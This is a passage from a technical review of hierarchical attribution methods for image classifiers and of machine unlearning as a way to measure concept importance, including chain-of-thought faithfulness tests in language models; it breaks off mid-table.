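Scoring concepts such as "dog", "spaniel" and "ear" in a flat list can count the same evidence more than once. Hierarchical attribution arranges the scores in levels, so a reader can trace the score of a whole to the scores of its parts.

Credit can be assigned through two different hierarchies. One consists of nested regions of the image, such as a zebra, its head and its ear. The other runs through the network's layers, where a late layer may compute "zebra" from "striped" and "hoofed", and an earlier one may compute "striped" from edges and colours. The two hierarchies needn't match. The network may use "striped" to compute "zebra", even though stripes cover most of the animal and aren't a separate part of it like the head.

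### Merging small regions into larger ones

Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, build the regions from the bottom up. Their method, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), needs a score for any group of pixels, and gets it by splitting every number inside the network into two parts. One part, $\beta$, comes from the group and the other, $\gamma$, from everything else. Where a layer multiplies its input by weights $W$ and adds a constant $b$, the two parts share the constant in proportion to their size:

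$$\beta' = W\beta + \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\,b$$

Many layers then apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. At these layers, the group's part becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta)$, the output it would produce alone, and $\gamma$ becomes the rest of the output. The group's score is the value of $\beta$ at the last layer.

Suppose a zebra detector needs both stripes and a mane, and computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ with both inputs equal to 1. The method adds half of the constant $-1$ to the stripes' input of 1, so the stripes score 0.5. The mane also scores 0.5, and the two together score 1. The method removes nothing from the picture, but it still has a built-in reference. A pixel with the value zero adds nothing to $\beta$ in any layer, so it gets no credit, just like a black pixel under a black reference.

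To build the tree, ACD scores each starting patch and takes the highest-scoring ones. It then ranks their neighbouring patches by how much adding each would raise the group's score, and repeats the process with the enlarged groups. In one example, a VGG-16 network classified a photograph of a hockey player as "puck". Separate patches on the puck and the player's skates both supported that answer, but the score for "puck" rose clearly above those of the other leading categories only when the two patches merged. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to treat skates as strong supporting evidence for pucks.

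They also tested whether the trees help people judge a network. They randomised 0.8% of VGG-16's weights, which lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 42.8% to 32.3%, and showed people explanations from both versions. According to a later review of the method, *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021), ACD was the only method with which people picked the better network more often than chance. On handwritten digits, it did about as well as the others. Only 11 people took part, so the ImageNet result is encouraging but tentative.

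ACD chooses merges using what Singh and colleagues call an interaction, but this quantity is only the rise in the group's score when a patch is added. In a network that only adds up the contributions of its pixels, that rise equals the patch's own score, so ACD would build a tree even though no two pixels interact. Subtracting the patch's own score would fix this case but not all others. For the zebra detector above, it gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, although the detector needs both features.

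### Opening regions from the top down

*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022) works in the opposite direction. Its method, h-Shap, explains yes-or-no classifiers. It cuts the picture into quarters and calculates each quarter's Shapley value, which is how much adding that quarter raises the network's output, averaged over all the orders in which the quarters could be added. Four quarters have $2^4 = 16$ subsets, so 16 runs of the network give all four values exactly. h-Shap discards every quarter whose value doesn't exceed a threshold, cuts the others into quarters again, and continues down to a chosen minimum size. While it examines a region, it masks everything outside with the average of the training pictures.

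In a picture divided into a 64 × 64 grid where only one cell matters, repeated quartering narrows the search to a block 32 cells wide, then 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Only one region is quartered at each of these six levels, and each quartering takes 16 runs of the network, so the search takes 6 × 16 = 96 runs. The exact calculation over all 4,096 cells would need $2^{4096}$ subsets, a number with 1,234 digits. With $k$ relevant cells out of $n$, the search takes at most $16\,k\log_4 n$ runs. Even if every cell mattered, only 1,365 regions would be quartered, for a total of 21,840 runs.

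This saving depends on the assumption that an irrelevant region has no relevant parts. Teneggi and colleagues assume more strongly that the classifier outputs "yes" if and only if at least one relevant cell is visible. For instance, a blood smear counts as infected if any blood cell in it is infected. Under this assumption, all relevant cells have equal Shapley values, and Teneggi and colleagues prove that h-Shap recovers the exact values when it searches down to single cells.

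The assumption fails if evidence cancels out. Suppose one quarter of a photograph contains stripes, which raise the zebra score by 1, and a saddle, which lowers it by 1. The quarter scores zero, so h-Shap never divides it and finds neither. The assumption can also fail when the classifier requires two features together. If the stripes are in one quarter and the mane is in another, each quarter correctly gets a value of ½. But when h-Shap divides the first quarter, it masks the mane, so no combination of the smaller pieces produces a "yes" and all four score zero. The same happens in the other quarter, so h-Shap finds neither the stripes nor the mane.

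Teneggi and colleagues met a version of this problem in malaria images. When h-Shap divided a blood smear into patches of 5 × 5 pixels, the map broke down because the network can't recognise an infected cell from so small a piece. They suggest trying a series of minimum sizes to find where the map starts to fail. An object that straddles the border between two quarters also causes trouble, but they expect that shifting the grid and averaging the results could reduce it.

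The tests used tasks that suit the assumption. A small network detected crosses among other coloured shapes, one ResNet18 network detected a particular stage of the malaria parasite, and another detected green traffic lights. The researchers measured how well each map covered the known locations of these objects. h-Shap was more accurate than the other Shapley-based methods on all three tasks, and between 10 and 100 times faster. Only Grad-CAM, a popular method that makes a coarse map from a late layer, was faster than h-Shap, but its maps were less accurate. The accuracy result is convincing for the crosses, because the network classified over 99% of the pictures correctly and nothing else in them revealed the answer. A traffic-light detector might also respond to something near the lights, and this measure would count a map that correctly showed this as wrong.

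### Fitting the tree to the picture

Quarters ignore what is in the photograph. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, use a tree that follows its colours. The method starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions for which

$$\text{colour range}^2 \times \text{area} \times \sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

is smallest, where all three quantities describe the merged region. It continues until one region covers the whole picture. Regions of even colour and compact shape therefore form early, and each region in the finished tree splits into the two from which it came.

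ShapBPT then assigns each region an Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value for players grouped into teams. Members of the region's own team can be present or absent individually, but every other team is either wholly present or wholly absent. In a tree with two branches, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the value of region 1 is its average gain over four cases: with nothing else visible, with 2, with 3 and 4, and with all three. The Shapley value also includes cases where only one of 3 and 4 is visible.

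The choice of tree can change the scores even when the classifier stays the same. Suppose a classifier outputs "zebra" when an image contains at least one of three parts: stripes, a mane or a striped tail. The Shapley value gives each part ⅓. If the tree pairs the stripes with the mane, the tail has an Owen value of ½ and the other two have ¼ each. Pairing the mane with the tail instead raises the stripes' score from ¼ to ½. The part outside the pair always gets twice the score of each of the others, although all three affect the classifier's output in the same way.

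Owen values also require far more network runs than h-Shap, which masks everything outside the region it is examining. ShapBPT has to consider each half of a region with and without the other half, so every split creates four cases to follow up. Expanding a balanced tree to depth $d$ takes $a(d) = 4\,a(d-1) + 2$ network runs. A tree that halves its regions needs 12 levels to reach the single cells of a 64 × 64 grid, or about 11.2 million runs. In practice, ShapBPT is limited to a fixed 100, 500 or 1,000 runs, which it uses on the regions with the largest values. A tree that separates the object from the background within a few splits makes good use of these runs.

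Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT with up to 11 settings of other methods in seven experiments covering ordinary classification, object detection, facial attributes and defects in hazelnuts. Their most direct comparison is with SHAP's Partition Explainer, which also uses Owen values but always cuts a rectangle in half along its longer side. ShapBPT did better overall on insertion, deletion and overlap with the object's true outline. With 100 runs it already beat most of the other methods. There were exceptions, such as a ResNet50 network where the rectangular cuts scored slightly better on insertion.

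Scoring attributions by their overlap with the object's outline favours a tree built from colour edges, whatever the network uses. One experiment avoids this objection by replacing the network with a formula that outputs the visible fraction of the object's pixels, so the correct attribution is the object itself. ShapBPT again beat the rectangular cuts at every budget. The colour tree therefore speeds up the search when the model relies on a whole object, but it may help less when the network relies on texture. For example, a black stripe next to a white one has the largest possible colour range, so the tree may join the white stripes to a pale sky before it joins them to the black ones.

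In a separate study, 20 graduate students each ranked four unlabelled maps for four pictures.

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| Partition Explainer | 6% | 3.24 |

Only ShapBPT's lead over the Partition Explainer was statistically significant at the 5% level. The students said they liked ShapBPT's crisp, clean maps, but this preference is not evidence that the maps are faithful.

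### Splitting concepts at earlier layers

A region shows where the evidence is without naming it. Fel, Picard and colleagues, in *CRAFT*, look for concepts in the activations and then split them into simpler ones. They collect the pictures to which the network gives one category, including those it gets wrong, and cut random crops from them. The activations of $n$ crops at one layer of $p$ neurons form a table $A$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. CRAFT approximates it as a product of two smaller tables,

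$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept vector, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop. No entry can be negative, so concepts can only add to one another. The concepts found for "chain saw" included the engine, the blade, a person's head, jeans, vegetation and a tree trunk.

Some concepts found near the output are hard to understand. Fel and colleagues attribute this to the last layers of a classifier, which have to bring all the pictures of a category together and so blend concepts that were separate in earlier layers. To break up a puzzling concept, they take the 10% of crops where it is strongest, go back to an earlier layer, and factorise the activations of just those crops. The new concept vectors are the sub-concepts, which they can split again in the same way.

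To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and runs the rest of the network to get an output $Y$. A value of 0 removes the concept and a value of 1 leaves it alone. The total Sobol index of concept $i$ is the share of the variation in $Y$ that would remain if every other multiplier were fixed:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \text{all multipliers except } M_i)\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

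If two concepts add up, so that $Y = M_1 + M_2$, each has an index of ½. If the output needs both, so that $Y = M_1M_2$, each has an index of 4/7, or about 0.57. These indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction. The index has no sign, so it is also ½ for each concept if $Y = M_1 - M_2$, where the second concept counts against the category. TCAV uses the signs of the effects but ignores their sizes.

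Fel and colleagues tested this ranking by deleting concepts from the rebuilt activations of more than 100,000 images. The category's score fell faster when they deleted concepts in order of Sobol index than in order of TCAV score. They also had people study a network's answers with different kinds of explanation, then predict its answers on new pictures. On huskies and wolves, a task with a known bias, people were right 91–97% of the time in three sessions with CRAFT's explanations, compared with 78–86% with Grad-CAM and 56–66% with no explanation. CRAFT also came first on photographs of leaves, by a small margin. On two species of fox, people did worse with CRAFT than with no explanation.

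A separate experiment tested the recursive step with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people. They had to find the intruder among five crops, the other four of which came from one concept. Experts succeeded 70.2% of the time with the original concepts and 74.8% with sub-concepts, a difference that could be due to chance. The others succeeded 61.1% and 67.0% of the time, a barely statistically significant difference. When shown a crop that belonged to both a sub-concept and its parent, about three quarters of each group thought it fitted the sub-concept better.

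These tests show that the sub-concepts make sense to people. But a smaller and more uniform set of pictures will usually look more coherent, however the network uses it. The procedure also only finds patterns at an earlier layer in pictures that contain the parent, without testing whether the network computes the parent from those patterns. A parachute concept might split into "canopy", "harness" and "blue sky" because parachute photographs contain all three, even if the later layer didn't use the sky.

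### Links from one layer to the next

Kim, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose the Model*, apply integrated gradients between layers of a ResNet50 to find which concepts in earlier layers produce a concept in a later one. To build concept vectors for each layer, they take the activations at one position in each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They are more likely to choose positions that matter for the output, so that skies and lawns don't dominate. They group these activations into eight times as many clusters as the layer has channels, and use the centre of each cluster as a concept vector. They can then describe the activations at any position as a sum of a few concept vectors.

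Let $u$ be the amounts of all the concepts in the earlier layer and $t(u)$ the strength of one chosen concept in the later layer. The contribution of earlier concept $q$ is

$$u_q \int_0^1 \frac{\partial t(\alpha u)}{\partial u_q}\, d\alpha$$

Kim and colleagues call this generalised integrated gradients. It is ordinary integrated gradients with concepts in place of pixels, another concept in place of the category, and an empty layer as the reference. Because all categories share one set of concepts, the method can also show what categories have in common. For example, a "bird chest" concept contributed to both "junco" and "house finch".

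The links were checked by removing earlier concepts one at a time, in order of contribution, and measuring how strong the later concept remained at the place where it was strongest. The test covered five later concepts in each of 20 images and several pairs of layers. The later concept faded much faster than when earlier concepts were removed in random order. Adding concepts to an empty layer in the same order sometimes made the later concept stronger than in the original image, so some links must suppress it. For example, if $t = u_1 - u_2$ with amounts of 2 and 1, the original strength is 1, but adding only the first concept brings it to 2.

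The test compared the ranking of links only with random order, which is easy to beat. The choice of concepts is also open to question. In the later layers, concepts from a sparse autoencoder did better on the combined insertion and deletion score, but Kim and colleagues preferred their own clusters, partly because they thought the autoencoder's concepts looked ambiguous.

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, link individual neurons instead of concept vectors. For a given picture, the method starts from neurons that are more active than they are for 99% of other pictures. It sets one of them to zero and records how far each neuron in the next layer drops. A link requires an unusually large drop. It also requires the two neurons to respond to similar pictures, which the method measures by the overlap between the sets of images that activate each of them most:

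$$\frac{|S_{\text{source}} \cap S_{\text{target}}|}{|S_{\text{source}}|}$$

The overlap must exceed the layer's average. The search then continues from each newly linked neuron until it finds no more links, and the result is a circuit. One photograph of a scoreboard produced 17 circuits, including one each for the sky, flags and a clock.

Kwon and colleagues set all the neurons in an image's circuits to zero and measured the raw output score, averaged over 100 images. For comparison, they also zeroed equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons and of neurons outside the circuits.

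| Network | Intact | Circuits silenced | Random neurons silenced | Neurons outside circuits silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

The circuits clearly contain neurons that matter for the picture. But each circuit starts from an exceptionally active neuron, while a random choice includes many that are nearly silent. Silencing the most active neurons would probably lower the score a good deal even if every link in the circuits were wrong. A fairer comparison would be to silence equally active neurons outside the circuits.

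Removing a link is a more specific test than silencing a neuron, because only one neuron in the next layer stops receiving the source's output. In the last block of ResNet50, removing the strongest links first steadily reduced performance, and restoring them first improved it quickly. An earlier method, which ranks links by gradients and builds a single circuit for the category, gave slightly steeper performance curves. Kwon and colleagues reply that their circuits separate the individual concepts in a picture, which a single circuit can't do.

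Those separate circuits can help explain mistakes. A ResNet50 classified a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Silencing the circuit that responds to typical soccer-ball pictures raised the score for the correct breed, as did doubling the activity of a circuit that responds to dogs of that kind.

The rules for drawing links leave out some of what the network computes. The overlap requirement drops strong links between neurons that respond to different pictures, because Kwon and colleagues regard them as spurious and impossible to interpret. These links affect the output as much as the links it keeps. The method also ignores any link through which one neuron suppresses another, although suppression does occur, since adding concepts in ResNet50 overshot the original strength. Because the method silences one neuron at a time, it can miss both links when either of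 two neurons is enough to keep a third active.

### Nested sets of components

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searches for nested sets of components, so that the best 1% lies within the best 2%, instead of testing components one by one. A component can be a neuron, a whole block of a layer or a connection between two blocks. Most of the work is on language models.

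Every component $i$ has an adjustable score $s_i$. At each training step the method draws a random budget $k$ and gives each component a weight between 0 and 1,

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into a probability, and the shift $c_k$ makes the weights add up to the budget. A component with weight 1 works normally. One with weight 0 gets the activation it would have for a different input, chosen so that the right answer is different. The method then adjusts the scores to bring the model's output closer to the original answer. With three components scoring 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every weight rises with the budget, so a larger set never drops a member of a smaller one.

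On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well a method finds the components behind a language model's behaviour, Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 and the next best entry 1.95. A method whose chosen components matched the full model at every set size would score about 1. Higher scores mean that the chosen components favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, presumably because the method has left out components that work against that answer. The large lead therefore does not come from reproducing the model more closely. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit and add a second one, which counts how often the right answer still wins and gives more weight to small sets. On that measure, their method beat integrated gradients for some kinds of component and came close behind for others.

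The same procedure works on weights. It compares a model before and after further training and identifies which weight changes explain the difference in behaviour. Arora and colleagues trained models on narrow tasks, such as answering French questions in German, and checked whether the new behaviour spread to other inputs, such as English questions. Restoring 0.1% of the weight changes recovered almost all of the improvement on new examples of the task. On some tasks, restoring so few changes kept the intended behaviour and nearly eliminated its spread to other inputs. On others, such as switching to British spelling, the intended behaviour and its spread appeared together as the researchers restored more of the changes.

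For images, the method has only been demonstrated on one photograph, of a dog and a cat. It ranked the 196 patches that a vision transformer receives, replacing each removed patch with a uniform colour. The dog's face and paws ranked highest, and the top 2% of patches (about four) were enough to make a dog breed the model's top prediction. The method also scored best among those compared, but it had trained on the same photograph to do well on that kind of measure. Arora and colleagues therefore present the result as a check that the method runs on vision models.

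A nested ranking can miss the best small sets. Suppose the eye is the most informative single patch, but the ears and muzzle together are more informative than any pair that includes the eye. The best set of two then doesn't contain the best set of one, so a method that requires nesting can't find both. This may be rare in language models. Arora and colleagues also ran two methods that search for a separate set at each size, without requiring nesting, and the sets they found were still nearly nested.

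### Whose hierarchy is it?

That result is useful because most of these methods would return a hierarchy whether or not the network had one. ShapBPT builds its tree before the network processes the picture, so an untrained network would get the same tree with different values attached. Teneggi and colleagues randomised all the weights of their cross detector, and the maps from h-Shap and every other method they compared degraded badly, as they should. That test shows that the values depend on the network, but it doesn't test the division into quarters, which the method fixed in advance. Similarly, CRAFT returns as many sub-concepts as the user requests.

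ACD's tree does depend on the network, since the network's own numbers determine the merges. Singh and colleagues report that adversarial changes to a picture left the trees largely the same, and take this as a sign that the trees capture something fundamental about the input. But adversarial changes are meant to alter the network's answer. If the answer changes and the tree doesn't, the tree is missing whatever caused the change, and may reflect the layout of the picture more than how the network uses it.

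One could test whether a tree of regions describes the network by checking the interactions it implies. If "head" is a real unit for the network, masking an ear should change the effect of masking the muzzle more than it changes the effect of masking an equally important patch of the flank. The pair scores of the Shapley–Taylor index measure these interactions and don't depend on any tree. If the tree's branches matched the strongest pairs, that would be some evidence that it describes the network. A tree that only followed colour edges could still be a convenient way to present the scores.

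Hierarchies across layers have a firmer basis, because later layers compute their activations from earlier ones. But the named concepts and selected links may not describe that computation. Researchers can test this directly by predicting how the later concept will change when a link is removed and then removing it, provided that the comparison includes links the method rejected.

Another approach is to build the hierarchy into the model. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) introduces HiCEM, a network that predicts named concepts as a step toward its answer and divides each into sub-concepts. People label only the broad concepts, such as the presence of a type of food in a picture of a kitchen. A sparse autoencoder then extracts finer distinctions from the activations of a model trained on those labels, and the new model learns to predict them. An expert can correct a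 sub-concept that the model got wrong. The paper reports that adding the finer concepts did not reduce accuracy, but notes that the autoencoder may not find meaningful ones. The first version has only two levels. *Digging Deeper* (2026) extends the design to more, though the depth of the hierarchy still depends on the designers.

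## Can a concept's importance be measured by making the weights forget it?

Most of the methods so far removed a concept from the picture or from the activations and left the weights unchanged. Unlearning changes the weights, so the concept should be missing for every picture the network receives afterwards. If a network forgets stripes and its "zebra" scores fall, it presumably relied partly on stripes to recognise zebras.

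### From a forgotten concept to a score

A researcher first chooses what the model should forget, usually by collecting examples, and then updates the weights with an unlearning method. Comparing predictions before and after the update makes sense only if it removed the target and little else, so the researcher has to check this first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network gives a photograph a "zebra" probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.55 after the network forgets stripes. The drop is 0.35, but almost any change to the weights does some harm. To estimate that harm, one can take a fresh copy of the network and make it forget something unrelated, such as teapots. If the probability then falls to 0.80, general damage accounts for 0.10 of the drop, and 0.25 is specific to stripes. With $\theta$ for the original weights, $\theta_s$ for the weights without stripes and $\theta_u$ for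 those without teapots, the calculation is

$$[F(\theta)-F(\theta_s)]-[F(\theta)-F(\theta_u)] = F(\theta_u)-F(\theta_s) = 0.80-0.55 = 0.25$$

The original prediction cancels out, so the score compares the two altered networks. The comparison is fair only if both have forgotten their targets to the same degree, since a control that has forgotten less makes the concept look more important than it is. The subtraction also assumes that the effects of general damage and of forgetting the concept add up, and whether they do depends on the scale. On the log-odds scale, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the three probabilities become 2.20, 0.20 and 1.39, and general damage accounts for 41% of the drop, compared with 29% on the probability scale.

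Checking that the target has gone is hard, because a network can stop showing a concept and still hold information about it. *Verifying Machine Unlearning with Explainable AI* (Pujol Vidal, Johansen and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking with attribution maps. Its example is a network that counts people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles in thermal images of a harbour front, and has to stop counting people. The researchers subtract the people from the labelled counts, train a new network from scratch on the corrected counts, and compare its heatmaps with those of several unlearned networks. If an unlearned network's heatmap still highlights people, the network may not have forgotten them. When unlearning is itself used for attribution, though, this check makes one attribution method depend on another.

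### Forgetting one step of an argument

The most fully worked example comes from language models. Before answering a question, a model can write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps that lead to the answer. These steps may not match the computation that produces the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) tests for this mismatch with FUR, or "faithfulness by unlearning reasoning steps". Earlier tests altered the written text, for instance by inserting a mistake, and recorded whether the answer changed. But a model given a faulty step can still retrieve the correct fact from its weights. FUR changes the weights to make the model unlearn the step, then prompts it to answer without written reasoning.

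Tutek and colleagues split each chain into sentences and unlearn one at a time, starting each time from the original model. Their unlearning method, negative preference optimisation, resembles gradient ascent but pushes less hard as the text becomes less likely. A second term in the loss keeps the model's output steady on four steps from other questions. They make five updates, changing only one matrix in each layer, where earlier work suggests models store facts. The loss covers only nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers, because unlearning whole sentences often left the model unable to write out any reasoning.

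They measure forgetting by the relative fall in the probability $p$ of the unlearned sentence:

$$E = \frac{p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

They don't aim for $E = 1$, since a model that could never produce the sentence would probably lose fluency. To check for damage, they ask the altered model 20 other questions from the same dataset and count the answers that stay the same. For each model and dataset, they chose the learning rate that caused the most forgetting while leaving about 19 of the 20 answers unchanged. At these learning rates, the sentence's probability fell by 19% to 72%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models, changed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

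The experiments tested four models on four sets of multiple-choice questions, using only the questions that a model answered the same way with and without written reasoning. Under FUR, a chain counts as faithful if forgetting at least one of its steps changes the answer. This happened for 22% to 71% of chains, while inserting mistakes changed the answer for 16% to 65%. FUR had the higher rate in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. The table gives the results for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether the rapper Eminem would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

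| Model | Chains: forgetting a step changes the answer | Chains: a mistake changes the answer | Single steps that change their own answer | Unrelated answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 30.7% | 32.3% | 14.3% | 4.3% |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 71.0% | 48.3% | 27.4% | 3.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.2% | 30.2% | 22.1% | 3.7% |
| Phi-3 mini | 22.2% | 49.7% | 8.2% | 1.8% |

Tutek and colleagues suggest that tests on the written text may underestimate faithfulness. The rates alone are not enough to show this, because stronger unlearning would have raised FUR's rate, and worse mistakes might have raised the rate from the text tests.

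The last two columns are closer to the zebra calculation. A chain averages six to nine sentences, so FUR gets that many chances to change each answer, and damage alone would change some answers. Comparing single steps removes this advantage. In all 16 combinations, forgetting a step changed the answer to its own question at least three times as often as it changed an unrelated answer. The true ratio may be somewhat lower, because the figure for unrelated answers averages over all five updates, which probably understates the damage after the last one, but most of the effect still seems to be specific to the question.

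The effect of unlearning a reasoning step may not be specific to that step. If the question is about Eminem, unlearning a sentence about his lyrics could also disturb other facts the model knows about him. A stricter control would unlearn, to the same degree, an equally relevant sentence that the model did not write, but FUR has no such control. Some steps also state the answer, so unlearning them makes the answer less likely almost by definition, and FUR then counts the chain of reasoning as faithful.

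An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. The unlearning may have failed, the model may have another way to reach the same answer, or the written step may have played no part. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their rates as a lower bound on faithfulness, provided the changes come from clean unlearning.

### Does stronger unlearning confirm the explanation?

While choosing learning rates, Tutek and colleagues found a correlation of 0.935 between how thoroughly a model forgot the steps and how often its answers changed. They take this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful. Each data point is one combination of model, dataset and learning rate, averaged over 30 questions. A higher learning rate causes both more forgetting and more general damage to the model, and the damage could produce the same pattern.

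In their own results, the damage grows quickly with the learning rate. For LLaMA-3 8B on StrategyQA, raising the rate tenfold, from 0.00001 to 0.0001, increased forgetting from 39% to 81% and the share of changed chains from 33% to 97%. It also increased the share of unrelated answers that changed from 5% to 41%. Across all 75 reported settings, damage to unrelated answers correlates with the share of changed chains at about 0.77. At the most destructive setting, half of the unrelated answers changed, so with eight steps to forget, nearly every chain would have counted as faithful regardless of how the model reasoned.

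Damage to unrelated answers doesn't fully explain the changed chains. In settings where at most 3% of unrelated answers changed, an average of 13% of chains changed when forgetting was below 10%, compared with 45% when forgetting was above 30%. The clearest case is LLaMA-3.2 3B on a set of science questions. As forgetting increased from 2% to 31%, the share of changed chains rose from 10% to 77%, while the share of changed unrelated answers stayed at about 3%.

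So the correlation shows that unlearning a step affects the answer to its question. It is much weaker evidence that the model reasons through that step, because unlearning any sentence on the same subject might have a similar effect that also grows with strength. When the answer changed, the model usually wrote a new chain that supported a different answer (in 67% to 94% of cases, as judged by another language model). This result is also limited, because Tutek and colleagues checked only cases in which the answer had changed both with and without written reasoning, so the new chain would be expected to support the new answer.

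Tutek and colleagues also asked 15 graduate students familiar with language technology how strongly 100 of the steps supported the predicted answer. The ratings correlated only weakly (0.15) with the fall in the answer's probability after unlearning, or 0.27 when steps whose removal made the answer more likely were excluded. They conclude that the steps a model relies on are not the ones people find convincing. The correlation may be low partly because the probability had fallen by more than 0.5 in 60 of the 100 cases, and correlations tend to be weaker when most cases are alike. Only one person rated each step.

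Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, have since used FUR to question a popular test of written reasoning. That test adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. If the model switches to that answer without mentioning the hint, its chain is labelled unfaithful, which happened in at least 80% of cases. FUR often gave a different result. For LLaMA-3.2 3B, at least half of the chains that failed the hint test and were suitable for FUR contained a step whose removal changed the answer. Results for LLaMA-3 8B were mostly similar, but Gemma 3 4B had lower rates. The two tests measure different things, since a chain can leave out one influence and still describe others correctly. An answer that depends on a hint may also be easier to change, so these rates need a control for general damage to the model,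 measured with the hints in place.

### Making a classifier ignore an artefact

Researchers have mostly used unlearning to repair image classifiers, and their experiments contain some of the comparisons that attribution needs. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) look for features that indicate a category only because of an accident in the training pictures. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. In ImageNet, for example, some pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, and some of stoles, a kind of shawl, show them on mannequins.

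Deleting all these pictures and retraining would also throw away good examples of cartons and stoles. Class artifact compensation (ClArC) keeps the pictures and makes the artefact uninformative. Its augmentative version pastes the watermark onto pictures from every category and continues training, so that the watermark no longer indicates a carton. Mannequin heads are harder to paste because they vary in position and shape. For such artefacts, ClArC fits a concept vector $v$ of length 1 at a hidden layer and changes the activations $h$ to

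$$h' = h - \bigl((h - z)\cdot v\bigr)\,v$$

Here $z$ is the average activation of pictures with the artefact, so $h'$ contains a typical amount of the artefact. During training, ClArC applies this change to a random half of the cases and adjusts only the later layers, which keeps the meaning of $v$ fixed.

The projective version uses the same formula but sets $z$ to the average for pictures without the artefact. It applies the formula each time the network classifies a picture and needs no further training. Anders and colleagues say this only suppresses the artefact and is not true unlearning, because the weights never change.

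Suppression may suit attribution better than fine-tuning because it leaves the later layers unchanged, so the change in the prediction shows how the original network responds when the artefact is missing. Fine-tuning allows those layers to make more use of the carton itself. If the prediction then recovers, the artefact will look less important than it was to the original network. ROAR, which removes pixels and retrains the network, has the same problem with redundant features.

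Anders and colleagues compared each network treated with augmentative ClArC with a control given the same amount of extra training on unaltered pictures. Both started from the same VGG-16 network and trained on 100 ImageNet categories. When every test picture carried a jigsaw pattern, the control's accuracy collapsed, while the treated network still classified about half correctly. A watermark common in pictures of garbage trucks barely affected either network, although attribution maps had marked it as highly relevant. The watermark may have helped the network recognise garbage trucks but been too weak to override evidence for other categories.

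At hidden layers, the treated networks did far better than the controls with all four artefacts. But the test added the same vector that the training had used, so it shows only that the networks learned to ignore that vector, whatever it represents. Anders and colleagues therefore also compared attribution maps from before and after the treatment. For a coloured pattern in pictures of ocarinas, a kind of flute, the maps showed that much of the pattern still mattered.

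In another case, the examples could not define the artefact, because every stole picture with rounded corners shows the same person in the same blue stole. Projection at an early layer made the corners lose relevance, but at a later layer it made the blue stole lose relevance. A score for "rounded corners" would therefore measure different things at different layers.

In one control, on coloured handwritten digits, Anders and colleagues replaced the learned vector with random ones, and accuracy dropped sharply. They conclude that the learned vectors are meaningful. But the drop is puzzling, because removing one random direction from a layer with many dimensions usually does very little, as in the experiments on BERT. The random vectors may have caused harm for another reason. For example, if they did not have length 1, the formula would distort the activations.

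### Forgetting a named concept in CLIP

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ICED*, unlearn concepts that have names. A language model that can process images describes the pictures in the forget set, and its phrases become a vocabulary of concepts. CLIP turns both pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, so ICED can describe a picture's list $z$ as a mixture of the phrases' lists, which form the columns of $C$:

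$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \|Cw - z\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k w_k$$

The weight $w_k$ is the amount of concept $k$ in the picture, and the penalty keeps most of these weights at zero, as in a sparse autoencoder. ICED then fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder using a loss with three terms. The forgetting term is meant to separate the target concept from the rest of the picture, although the published formula uses the weights of all the concepts, not just the target's. The second term preserves the picture's other concepts, and the third keeps CLIP accurate on the retain set.

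The forgetting works well. In one version of CLIP, accuracy on box turtles fell from 68.0% to 1.2%, while accuracy on the retained categories rose slightly, from 48.7% to 50.7%. Lin and colleagues also made CLIP forget aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and repeated the experiment leaving out parts of the loss.

| Terms in the loss | Accuracy on aeroplanes | Accuracy on the other nine categories | Change for the other nine |
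|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 54.1% | 66.6% | – |
| Forgetting only | 0.0% | 40.5% | −26.1 points |
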